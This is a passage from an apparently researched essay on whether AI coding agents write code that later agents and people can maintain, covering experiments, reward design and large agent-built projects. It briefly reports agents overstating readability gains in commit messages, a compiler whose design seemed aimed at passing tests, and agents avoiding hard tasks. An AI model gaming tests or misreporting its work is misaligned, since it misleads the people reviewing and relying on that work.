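Agents working on real projects seldom say they are changing code to make it more readable. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched the messages attached to about 1.4 million commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding agents. Only 0.3% of the messages contained words such as "readability" or "clarity". Agents may well have made other code more readable without mentioning it, and the researchers don't give a comparable figure for people.

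They measured 403 of these commits that changed Python code. The maintainability index, which combines length, complexity and the number of different symbols in the code, got worse in 56.1% of them. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%. Some commits also contained unrelated changes, and the measures can miss improvements. In one commit, an agent replaced awkward text-handling code with a single call to a standard function, which is clearly easier to read. Still, an agent's claim that it has improved readability isn't good evidence that the code has become simpler.

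### The same task on human and agent code

The CodeThread experiment, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compares how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code, a comparison that SlopCodeBench doesn't allow. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four collections of real software problems. For each task, they emptied the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and asked an agent to write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests but didn't already solve the task. The same model then attempted the task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the human original.

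The table shows how much more or less often each model succeeded on agent code than on human code, in percentage points. It includes only the tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version.

| Collection | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
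| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Models usually did worse when they started from agent code, but several of the differences amount to a single task. FeatBench has only 16 tasks in this comparison, so Claude's 6.2-point advantage on agent code is one task. The percentages for SWE-bench Multilingual imply that it has 32 tasks, so each 3.1-point difference there is also one task. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, which has about 260 tasks, many of which involve changes to several files. Three of the four models did clearly worse there on agent code, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so chance accounts for some of the variation.

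A conference version of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reports that complexity and verbosity also increased more when agents built on agent code.

### What later agents needed

The CodeThread researchers next looked for differences between the two starting versions that could predict which would work better. In 405 cases the agent had succeeded on one version and failed on the other, and in 64.7% of these it had succeeded on the human code. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome, and found that differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and length did not significantly predict the result.

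Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors did. When the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the human version would work were 1.83 times as high. If those odds were otherwise 1.5 to 1, or 60%, the change would raise them to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The library's program might contain a function like this:

```python
def find_member(card):
    return members[card]
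```

It raises an error if nobody has that card number. An agent asked to rewrite it might produce this instead:

```python
def find_member(card):
    return members.get(card)
```

This version returns an empty value for an unknown card. Both versions are easy to read and pass a test that looks up a real member. If the checkout desk relies on the error to reject unknown cards, the second version could let a stranger borrow a book. A later agent that assumes the lookup raises an error would build on a mistake.

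The regression explains only a small part of the pattern. A language model that examined the failures on agent code traced about a fifth of them to a change of this kind, and the researchers haven't identified the cause of most of the others. The experiment shows that code can score well on the usual measures and still cause problems for later agents. It doesn't establish that readability is useless to those agents, because the researchers didn't measure how good the names were or ask people to read the code.

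Pan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that correct behaviour matters most. In the experiment that found little difference in token use, they took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. They completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. If the earlier tasks' tests also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

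Most of this loss came from faults already in the agents' earlier code, which failed at least one test from a previous task in 68% of cases. The agents couldn't see these tests and almost never repaired the faults. When their earlier code had passed every test and hadn't already solved the next task, the agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code (57.0% against 54.3%, a difference that could be chance).

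In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from text. The function split the text into lines and dropped the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. For the next task, the agent read this code, reused the same method and failed again. It evidently understood the code well enough to copy it, and more readable code wouldn't have helped it see that the method was wrong.

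Pan and colleagues also measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including length and cognitive complexity. None predicted when those changes would make the next task harder. Simpler changes did make an agent more likely to complete a task it had failed on the developers' code, but this analysis was exploratory and had few cases.

The results of the two experiments don't fully agree. CodeThread's agent code had also passed the existing tests, yet agents still did worse on it, possibly because Pan and colleagues used newer models and smaller tasks. Their typical change was 17 lines in a project of about 1,700, whereas SWE-bench Pro often requires edits across several files. Code quality could matter more in the larger projects. CodeThread's existing tests may also have missed more of the behaviour that later tasks depended on.

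Both results still weaken the dependence argument. Agents need code that works as the rest of the program expects, and good tests may provide much of what they need without making the code readable to people. Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by running the earlier tests rather than reviewing agents' code for style. That may keep agents productive, but it doesn't help people who check the code by reading it.

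### Why agents don't write for their successors

The online discussion of messy AI code began with two programs for breadth-first search, which finds the shortest distance from a set of starting points to every other point in a network. The first was in the style of the original GPT-4. It was short and its purpose was obvious, but it would have crashed because the last line used a variable that didn't exist. The second was in the style of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, leading models in early 2025. It worked but was several times as long, with checks for empty inputs, duplicate starting points and invalid neighbours. It also had a branch to handle finding a shorter route to a point it had already reached, which can't happen in this kind of search.

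The person who posted the two programs wrote them as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how often models write this way. The accompanying explanation is plausible, though. The original GPT-4 learned to imitate existing code and to please human raters. Later models also had to write code that worked when the training system ran it. A bug loses them the reward, whereas an unnecessary check reduces it little, if at all, and might occasionally prevent a failure.

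Training could also lead models to write code that is too terse. Another commenter noticed o3 leaving out comments and deleting existing ones, and guessed that it had earned higher rewards for shorter code.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, finds that systems for generating code from a description generally base their rewards on whether the code works. One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average. If *Rᵢ* is 1 when attempt *i* passes the tests and 0 when it fails, and *R̄* is the average for the group, the attempt receives the weight

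*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − *R̄*

A positive weight makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each of those 8 gets a weight of 0.5. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that pass-or-fail rewards like this can't distinguish between fixes of different quality.

The attempt also ends before anybody has to maintain the code, so the model isn't rewarded for making later agents' work easier. That doesn't prove that such training caused the messy code, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models improved so much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, unless OpenAI had begun to reward something besides passing tests.

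### Training agents to write better code

Xiaomi has tried adding quality to the reward. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe a method in which a second AI agent compares all the attempts at a task. It reads the code, runs checks where necessary and ranks the attempts that passed the tests. Its initial scores depend on five criteria:

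| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise changes in the right places | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the rest of the codebase | 10% |

The grader counts redundant branches and fallback code against an attempt, so it should prefer the idiomatic `late_fee` to the bloated one. Each passing attempt receives a quality factor *fᵢ* of up to 1, and the training system changes its weight to

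*Aᵢ* = (1 − *R̄*) × *fᵢ* / *f̄*

where *f̄* is the average factor among the passing attempts. Suppose again that 8 of 16 attempts pass, and that 6 are equally good (*f* = 1) while 2 have major faults (*f* = 0.2). The average factor is 0.8, so each good attempt receives 0.5 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each poor one 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.125. The total is still 4, as it was when all eight received 0.5. This matters because training became unstable when the researchers reduced the weights of poor attempts without increasing those of good ones.

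MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters, was trained with and without the quality ranking. Claude Opus 5 then scored the resulting code on 30 tasks without being told which version had written it. The average score was 4.03 out of 5 with the ranking and 3.70 without. Edits made by the version trained with the ranking were more precise, included fewer unnecessary changes and had fewer side effects.

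The model trained with the ranking wrote better code without passing fewer tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, its pass rate peaked at 63.4%. The other version fell from 58.5% to 50.2%, and the researchers stopped training it. They took the quality scores at that point, so some of the gap in quality may reflect the second model's general decline. Claude also judged quality by the same five criteria as the grader in training, so the scores may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy those criteria. In Kadam's tests, repeatedly correcting code to satisfy an automatic checker reduced the checker's warnings, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model.

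Quality rewards are also slow to compute. Xiaomi's grader takes about ten minutes to compare each group of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 took more than half an hour when the researchers used it instead. They still went on to use the method in larger training runs for two MiMo models, so at least one developer now thinks it's worth the time.

Dong and colleagues want the method to reduce the work people do to review and correct an agent's changes. They didn't test whether later agents found the code easier to extend. Their results show that developers can train models to write cleaner code, but the pressure to do so came from human users, not from agents' own needs. If people stopped reviewing the code, that reason for rewarding its quality would weaken.

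A more direct way to train for maintenance would be to have another agent extend the code and reward the first agent according to how well that went. This would make training more expensive, because each attempt would need at least one further task. It would also be hard to tell which of the first agent's decisions deserved the reward, since, as *The Verification Horizon* points out, a finished repository results from many intermediate decisions. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that agents trained this way might first learn to keep old tests passing. They would learn to write clearer code only if clarity helped the next agent succeed or use fewer resources.

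## Whether people and models find the same code hard

The fourth claim in the dependence argument is that code that later agents can change easily also suits people. If it doesn't, people wouldn't benefit even if developers rewarded agents for writing such code. Some features of code may be hard for both people and models, and others for only one of them, so the most useful experiments change one feature at a time and keep the program's behaviour the same.

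### Formatting

Indentation and line breaks let people see a program's structure at a glance. A model receives code as a sequence of tokens, so it may not need this formatting. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Each model read a problem description and a program with its middle missing, then had to fill the gap. The researchers supplied the program once with normal formatting and once with only the indentation, spaces and line breaks that the language required.

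Removing the formatting cut the code in the input by about a quarter (24.5% according to the abstract, 25.8% in the results). The reduction was 34.9% in Java but only 6.5% in Python, where indentation and line breaks are part of the grammar. No model's pass rate fell by more than 4.2 percentage points in any language, and none of the falls was statistically significant.

The models still wrote formatted code, so their output had only about 2.5% fewer tokens. With a detailed instruction to leave out formatting, GPT-4o used 26% to 36% fewer output tokens in Java, C++ and C# and was no less accurate, but its pass rate in Python fell from 71.5% to 59.7%. Given the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 also deleted spaces that the language requires, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, and its pass rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

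Fine-tuning on 50 unformatted Java examples cut Gemini 1.5's output tokens by 36% and GPT-4o's by 25%, with no significant change in accuracy. So models seem to format code by default even when they don't need to, and developers could change this with little training.

These models are old, and filling a gap in a short program is easier than finding a bug in a large one. In *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, Hrubec and Cito (2026) tried a harder task with a somewhat newer model. Their agent picks the files most likely to matter, puts up to 100,000 tokens of them into one prompt and asks the model for a fix. With ordinary code, GPT-5-mini fixed 50% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, whose projects are all in Python. Removing comments and spare spacing and shortening names, among other changes, shrank the input by 42%, but the share of bugs fixed fell to 38%.

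They also tested the changes separately, using GPT-4.1 on 100 of the bugs.

| Change to the code | Bugs fixed | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | – |
| Blank lines removed | 41 | 2% |
| Spaces around operators removed | 41 | 8% |
| Indentation reduced | 36 | 3% |
| Comments removed | 45 | 11% |
| Built-in descriptions of functions and classes removed | 43 | 22% |
| Variable names shortened | 38 | 3% |
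| Variable names shortened, with a lookup table | 43 | 2% |
| Function names shortened | 42 | 3% |
| Function names shortened, with a lookup table | 47 | 1% |

The researchers ran each version only once, so a difference of five bugs could easily be chance. The biggest loss came from reducing the indentation, but the model may have understood that code well enough. It had to write its fix with the usual four spaces per level, and it sometimes indented incorrectly and produced code that Python rejected. Hrubec and Cito expect that correcting the indentation with software would recover much of the loss.

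Formatting may therefore matter somewhat more to models than the first study suggests. But if agents started storing unformatted code, people could restore the layout almost immediately. Pan, Sun and colleagues built a tool that removes or restores formatting in 76 milliseconds per program on average, and the program's structure stayed the same in every test. One small loss is that a formatter can't determine where a programmer would have left a blank line between two steps.

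### Names

A name can tell the reader what a piece of code is for when the rest of the code doesn't make that clear. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise Python classes (groups of related functions and data), then replaced the names and asked again. GPT-4o scored every summary out of 100 against a reference. The average score fell by 11 points for DeepSeek V3, 15 for Qwen3-Coder, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick and 29 for GPT-4o itself.

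One of the classes was a Minesweeper game. GPT-4o recognised it from the original code, but without the names it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned the game. Summaries of programming-contest solutions lost much less, at most 5.6 points. Contest programmers already use names like `a` and `n`, and the algorithm usually shows what the code does.

The models also had to predict what programs would output, and a program's output doesn't depend on its names. Most did worse after the renaming, though how much worse depended on the new names. On the contest solutions, neutral placeholders such as `var1` lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 75.5%, and DeepSeek V3's only from 99.3% to 98.6%. Names that looked almost identical to each other lowered the two models' accuracy to 68.7% and 91.8%. People would presumably find those names difficult too.

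Part of the loss may come from models recalling fewer memorised answers. When the researchers changed the inputs so that the correct output was different, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output for nine contest solutions with the original names, five with the near-identical names and three with misleading names. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found a similar effect in agents, which did significantly worse on SWE-bench Verified when names and other cues in the repositories changed. The paper attributes this partly to familiarity with the original repositories. A model has no such familiarity with a private codebase, so tests on public code may exaggerate how much good names help.

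Models also tend to rate code as less readable when its names are poor. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, had nine models rate the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, then rate them again with the variables and methods renamed after vegetables and spices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its rating of every class, by between 20% and 78%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B left four ratings unchanged. Across all the models' explanations, complaints about poor names rose from 4 to 890. SonarQube's results didn't change. But the ratings show only that models can apply the standard advice about names, not that bad names would affect their work.

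Hrubec and Cito's results are closer to real work. The model fixed 46 bugs with the original variable names, 38 with short names, and 43 with short names and a table of the originals. These differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that the model needed the meaning of the names. Short names reduced the input by only 3%, so agents have little to gain from using them.

As with the stripped `late_fee`, fixed rules can restore lost formatting but not lost names, because only the layout follows from the program's structure. Suppose a car park charges residents 10 cents an hour and everybody else 25. Its fee function could have the same body as `late_fee`, and if an agent renamed both to `f`, no fixed rule could determine from the code alone which was which. Unless the old names were saved in a table, somebody would have to guess them from the surrounding code.

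Models often guess wrong when they try to recover the original names in code. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 51 Java projects whose names had been replaced by obfuscators, tools that deliberately make code hard to understand. In the best setting, a model recovered 16.4% of the names exactly. For fields, which hold an object's data, the best result was 32.9%. Some of the other guesses were still useful, such as `logger` for `log`. Stronger models would probably do better, but they can also pass on mistakes already in the code. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed code, and a person reading the result might have no reason to doubt them.

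### Abbreviations and compressed text

Abbreviating words can remove information from a text, while removing spaces does not. This may be why abbreviations made the file 17% shorter but the whole session 67% longer in Ustynov's log test. For example, the entry for a payment on order 4521 that failed because of insufficient funds became `|E|PS|pf|o=4521|rs=insuf_funds`. The model took about a minute and a half with the readable log and seven minutes with the compressed one.

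However, another of the formats raises doubts about this explanation. It kept the full names and mainly changed the layout and timestamps, which made the file 12% shorter, yet the session still used 27% more tokens. The layout may have mattered too, or sessions may vary a lot, and one session per format isn't enough to tell. The test is also very weak evidence about abbreviated code because it used only one model and 200 events, and looking up facts in a log is a different task from changing code.

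A much larger experiment also found that shorter text can cost more. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared 2,908 runs of Claude Code on 103 tasks. Some runs used tools that shorten command output before the model reads it. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the output tokens but raised the bill by 6.8%. An agent that is missing information may search again or run more tests, which can cost more than the shorter output saves.

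Even a perfect tool of this kind couldn't have saved much. In their breakdown of costs, everything a user could shorten, including the code the agent opened, accounted for about 6% of the total, while the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions accounted for 75%. The tasks were short, averaging about 4.5 turns in the main experiment, and code would probably account for more of the cost in longer tasks. Code made up more than 90% of the tokens in Hrubec and Cito's agent, which puts whole files into its prompt. But compact code with a quarter fewer tokens probably won't cut a company's bill by a quarter.

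### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Another way to compare people and models is to give them the same code and see where each goes wrong. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions without running them. Each function came in five versions, and each student saw only one version of a given function. Some versions had meaningless or misleading names. Others had a rearranged control flow, meaning that the steps no longer appeared in a natural order. For example, `late_fee` might become:

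```python
def late_fee(days_late, is_member):
    step = 0
    while step < 2:
        if step == 1:
            fee = max(0, days_late) * rate
            step = 2
        elif step == 0:
            rate = 10 if is_member else 25
            step = 1
    return fee
```

This still charges a member 30 cents for three days, but the reader has to track `step` to see that the second block runs first.

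In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave seven small models the same 20 functions, in all five versions. They used 21 different prompts and ran one of them five times, so each model attempted each version of a function 25 times. The table compares the students with the two most accurate models.

| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
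|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Rearranged control flow | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged control flow | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

The students lost more accuracy from rearranged control flow than from misleading names, while both models lost more from misleading names. The students gave only about 120 answers per version, so even their nine-point drop in the last row could be due to chance. They took about a minute longer on the altered versions than on the originals, which averaged 140 seconds. Meaningless names may therefore have slowed them down without causing many more mistakes. Most versions, including the originals, called the function `myFunct`, so even the original code gave the students less help than ordinary code would.

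Le, Nguyen and Nguyen then measured whether the models found the same items difficult as the students did, where an item is one version of one function. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings from easiest to hardest. If *dᵢ* is the difference between item *i*'s two ranks, there are *n* items and none of them tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

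Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a model ranked four items by difficulty in the same order as people did, but with the two easiest swapped, ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For the four models trained to reason step by step, the correlation with the students was between 0.30 and 0.47, and statistically significant in each case. For the other three it was between 0.02 and 0.10, and not significant for any of them. This is some evidence that models that reason through code have difficulty with the same items as people.

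A correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the rankings. Noise in the students' results may have lowered the correlation, since 600 answers spread over 100 items is only about six per item. The model with that correlation, Phi-4 Mini, was right 3% to 6% of the time, so its ranking of the items depends on a few successes, some of which could be lucky guesses on functions that return only true or false.

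The correlation may also reflect how hard the calculations are rather than how the code is written. One function produces a series in which each number is the sum of the previous three, and the students had to work out that the answer for an input of 14 was 927. That takes a lot of mental arithmetic however clear the code is. A better test would compare each function with altered versions of itself and check whether the changes that cause people the most trouble also cause models the most trouble.

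The experiment also doesn't show much about today's agents. None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, and leading models might predict the outputs of nearly all these short functions correctly, leaving few mistakes to compare. Predicting an output is also only one part of maintaining a program. In the earlier test, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the code, didn't track CodeHealth, so a whole codebase may still be hard for models and people to work with for different reasons.

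### File size, layers and duplication

People's and agents' interests may differ most over how to organise a program. People divide code into small files partly because they can't keep a large one in mind. For an agent, each extra file can mean another tool call. Ustynov therefore suggests dividing files by how the team tests and deploys the code, or by which parts people develop at the same time, rather than to suit human memory.

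Very long files cause problems for agents too. Ustynov acknowledges that models can overlook information in the middle of a long context, and in the code-review study agents used many more tokens when files ran to thousands of lines. In *RHO* (2026), Codex, running GPT-5.5, developed robot-control programs and reached a success rate of 70.0% when it started from a repository with several files and 63.9% when it started from a single file. The first run cost $2,821 and the second $1,665. The repository also gave the agent more initial structure to build on, so the number of files may not explain the difference.

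An agent working alone may still not divide its code into separate files. In one comparison in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while a group of agents wrote 22 files. A later agent or a person could search the long file for a function, but the person would have more trouble than the agent getting an overview of the program.

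Layers are another possible source of conflict. They let a programmer use one part of a system without reading how it works inside, but an agent may have to open a file for every layer. Ustynov recommends short chains of well-named functions instead. Results from Trivedi and Schmitt suggest that the number of layers matters less than whether they help the agent find the right place in the code. The named helpers in the bytecode library helped with this, but the extra ones in Genie didn't. Fewer layers would probably also help a person who has to trace one web request through eight Java files.

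Duplication, Seemann's example, looks like the clearest conflict. Ustynov also thinks the case against it is weaker for agents, although he still considers large-scale repetition harmful. But agents would have to be very reliable to keep the copies consistent. If an agent updates each copy correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it would update ten copies correctly about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), leaving them inconsistent after about one change in ten. Trivedi and Schmitt's messy programs had other faults besides duplication, so their results can't show how much duplication alone hinders an agent.

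Some documents could help both people and models, however the code is structured. Ustynov proposes a file called `CODEMAP.md` that lists a program's modules, where it starts, which functions call which and what each one does. An agent could read the file at the start of a session, and a new team member could use it too. He hasn't tested whether it saves agents any work.

The evidence for the dependence argument's fourth claim is strongest for names, which are also the hardest feature to restore. The evidence is much weaker for formatting, but people could restore that with a formatter.

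| Feature | Helps people | Helps agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation, spaces and line breaks | Yes | A little, at most | Moderate: ten older models on short programs, and one small test on real bugs |
| Clear, accurate names | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong for understanding what code is for, weaker for changing it |
| Comments | Often, if they add something | Sometimes | Weak and mixed |
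| Full words instead of abbreviations | Yes | Probably | Very weak: one small test, on logs |
| Straightforward control flow | Yes | Probably | Moderate: short functions, students and small models |
| Files of moderate length | Yes | Probably, though very small files may cost more to read | Weak: few direct comparisons |
| Few layers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Weak: mostly practitioners' reports and single examples |
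| Little duplication | Yes | Unclear | Very weak: no test of duplication alone |

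## Agent teams and successive models working on one codebase

The experiments on names, formatting and control flow used short programs or small numbers of tasks. In a few real projects, agents have written a hundred thousand lines of code or more while people wrote almost none. These projects had no control group, and most of the accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, but the accounts describe what went wrong as the code grew and what people did about it.

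### OpenAI's agent-written product

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI created an empty repository for a new product and decided that people would write none of its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the result five months later. The repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, had used Codex to produce about 1,500 merged changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

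In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he says that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what tool, rule or document it lacked, then had Codex add it.

People can review a change before Codex merges it, but they don't have to. Agents review each other's changes and revise them until the reviewing agents approve them. By the time of the interview, most human review happened after merging. Lopopolo reads a sample of the code to see where the agents need help, much as the technical lead of a 500-person organisation might. A person still tests the app and approves it before each release.

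### Layers, checks and clean-up agents

The team first put everything the agents needed to know into one large instruction file. It took up space in the context window, soon went out of date and contained so many rules that none stood out. The engineers replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines for a folder of design documents, plans and quality grades. For complex work, agents also save a plan in the repository with a log of progress and decisions, so a later agent can continue the work. One agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

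Each business area of the product, such as its settings, has the same fixed layers, from data types to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction. If the library's program followed this design, the screen that displays a fine could call the function that calculates it, but the function couldn't call the screen. Automatic checks written by Codex enforce these rules, along with naming conventions and limits on file size. An agent that breaks a rule gets an error message explaining how to fix the problem.

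The code still became messier, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. When they couldn't keep pace with the agents, they wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared helpers instead of writing new ones, and checking data where it enters the program instead of guessing its structure. Background agents now search for violations on a schedule and propose small repairs. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

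### Code for future agents

Lopopolo requires the code to be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs", and accepts that it doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences. His standard doesn't require the code to be readable to people.

Most of the team's rules would help people too. Consistent names, clear boundaries and an up-to-date map of the code are standard advice for large teams. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. He also compares an agent to a new employee, who can't know what the team agreed in a chat three months earlier unless somebody wrote it down.

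The team's preference for "boring" technology has a similar effect. Such technology is common in training data, its interfaces seldom change, and many programmers know it. In some cases, though, the team had Codex reimplement part of a public library. An agent can inspect and change this code directly, but a programmer who knows the public library has to learn how the team's version differs.

The interview gives clearer signs that the codebase suits agents better than people. The codebase has about 500 packages, which Lopopolo considers excessive for an ordinary seven-person team but sensible if each person does the work of 10 to 50 people. He told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. A colleague once replaced the connection that agents used to operate the app, and he did not notice because Codex kept working as before. The team meets for 45 minutes every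 day, largely to keep its members up to date on the project.

Teams can even start to see making things understandable to people as a waste of time. After some users reported that the app was slow, an engineer spent an afternoon building a tool with Codex to display the performance data they had sent. Lopopolo later decided this had been a mistake, because Codex could have read the data and found the answer in minutes. He was talking about debugging, but a team could apply the same reasoning to source code.

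New engineers don't seem to need to read much of the code either. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that each new hire made the team faster within two weeks, because everybody worked through Codex, which already had the team's accumulated advice. This shows that newcomers can easily work on the repository with an agent, but not whether they could follow the code without one.

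### What happened as the models changed

OpenAI's repository is also the best available example of successive models sharing a codebase. The team began with an early Codex model and was using GPT-5.5 by June 2026. Newer models could evidently build on what older ones had written. After GPT-5.2 came out, merged changes rose from about 3.5 per engineer per day to between 5 and 10. Tessl reports 70 per engineer per week with GPT-5.5. It also gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, which would make the increase twentyfold, but OpenAI's own article says 3.5 a day, so the increase was probably about fourfold.

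The team had to make adjustments for new models. GPT-5.3 was less likely than GPT-5.2 to wait for slow commands, partly because Codex could now run them in the background. The team decided that the app had to build in less than a minute, and switched build systems three times in a week to achieve this. Lopopolo wouldn't expect such quick switching to be possible in a codebase where people have opinions about their tools.

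This somewhat supports the idea that code written to common conventions will suit a newer model. But all these models came from OpenAI, and the same team maintained the rules throughout, so the project doesn't show how well a different company's model would handle the code. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture will remain over several years.

The repository is private, so outsiders can't judge how readable its code is. Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks could assess only OpenAI's article. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), she concludes that the team made its agents more reliable by restricting how they could build the product. She also notes that the article contains little about how the team verified the product's behaviour, and that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

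### A compiler that experts can follow

Anthropic published the code of the C compiler that 16 parallel agents wrote, so outside programmers can read it. To claim a task, an agent saved a small text file named after the task. When it finished, it merged the other agents' latest changes with its own and deleted the file. An agent stuck on a bug often left a list of failed approaches.

Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests on every change. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. He solved this by having an established compiler, GCC, compile most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different part of the kernel. But new features and fixes still often broke existing features,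 and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6.

Chris Lattner, who helped build LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, found the code familiar. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) describes a textbook design with very good documentation and many of the same concepts as LLVM. He compares the compiler to an early version by a strong undergraduate team. Some design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler will work well beyond those tests.

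So at least one expert could follow the overall design of a large program that agents wrote. Lattner's explanation, that the model had learned from decades of human-written compilers, supports the training-data argument more than the dependence argument. The project also doesn't show how a newer model would handle the code. Anthropic's project page, *Claude's C Compiler*, lists an assembler and a linker, which Carlini had described as unfinished, but it attributes all of the code to Opus 4.6.

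### A browser that scores badly for people

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on Cursor's browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines. At first all the agents had equal status and used a shared file to claim tasks. They held on to their claims for too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

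Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners divide up the work, and each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the worker then sends the planner a written handoff describing the work and any concerns, discoveries and departures from the plan. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once.

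The first version of the browser had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions. For a later run, people specified which libraries the agents mustn't use, and the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. This left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days.

According to Lin, new agents could still understand the browser's code and make meaningful progress despite its size. People would probably find it much harder. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counted over 3 million lines. It rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees, and 2.1 for architecture.

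Of these projects, the browser comes closest to being readable to agents but not to people, though the evidence has two weaknesses. Cursor gave no measurements to support its statement about its agents, and the low score comes from a company that sells code analysis, not from people who tried to change the code. Cursor also presented the browser as an experiment, not a finished product.

Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly of Mozilla, looked at the project and had a similar impression, though. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes him calling it "incredibly bloated". Medhurst pointed out that two other browser projects, Servo and Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each. Willison describes an engineer who used a single agent to produce a good basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws pages, in three days and 20,000 lines.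 The renderer wasn't equivalent to Cursor's browser, but it suggests that agents can write far less code when a skilled person directs them closely.

### A rewrite that people were meant to maintain

In May 2026, up to 64 Claude agents at a time rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had more than half a million lines. The rewrite took 11 days and added over a million lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says one of the two big questions at the start was how to make sure the team could still maintain the result.

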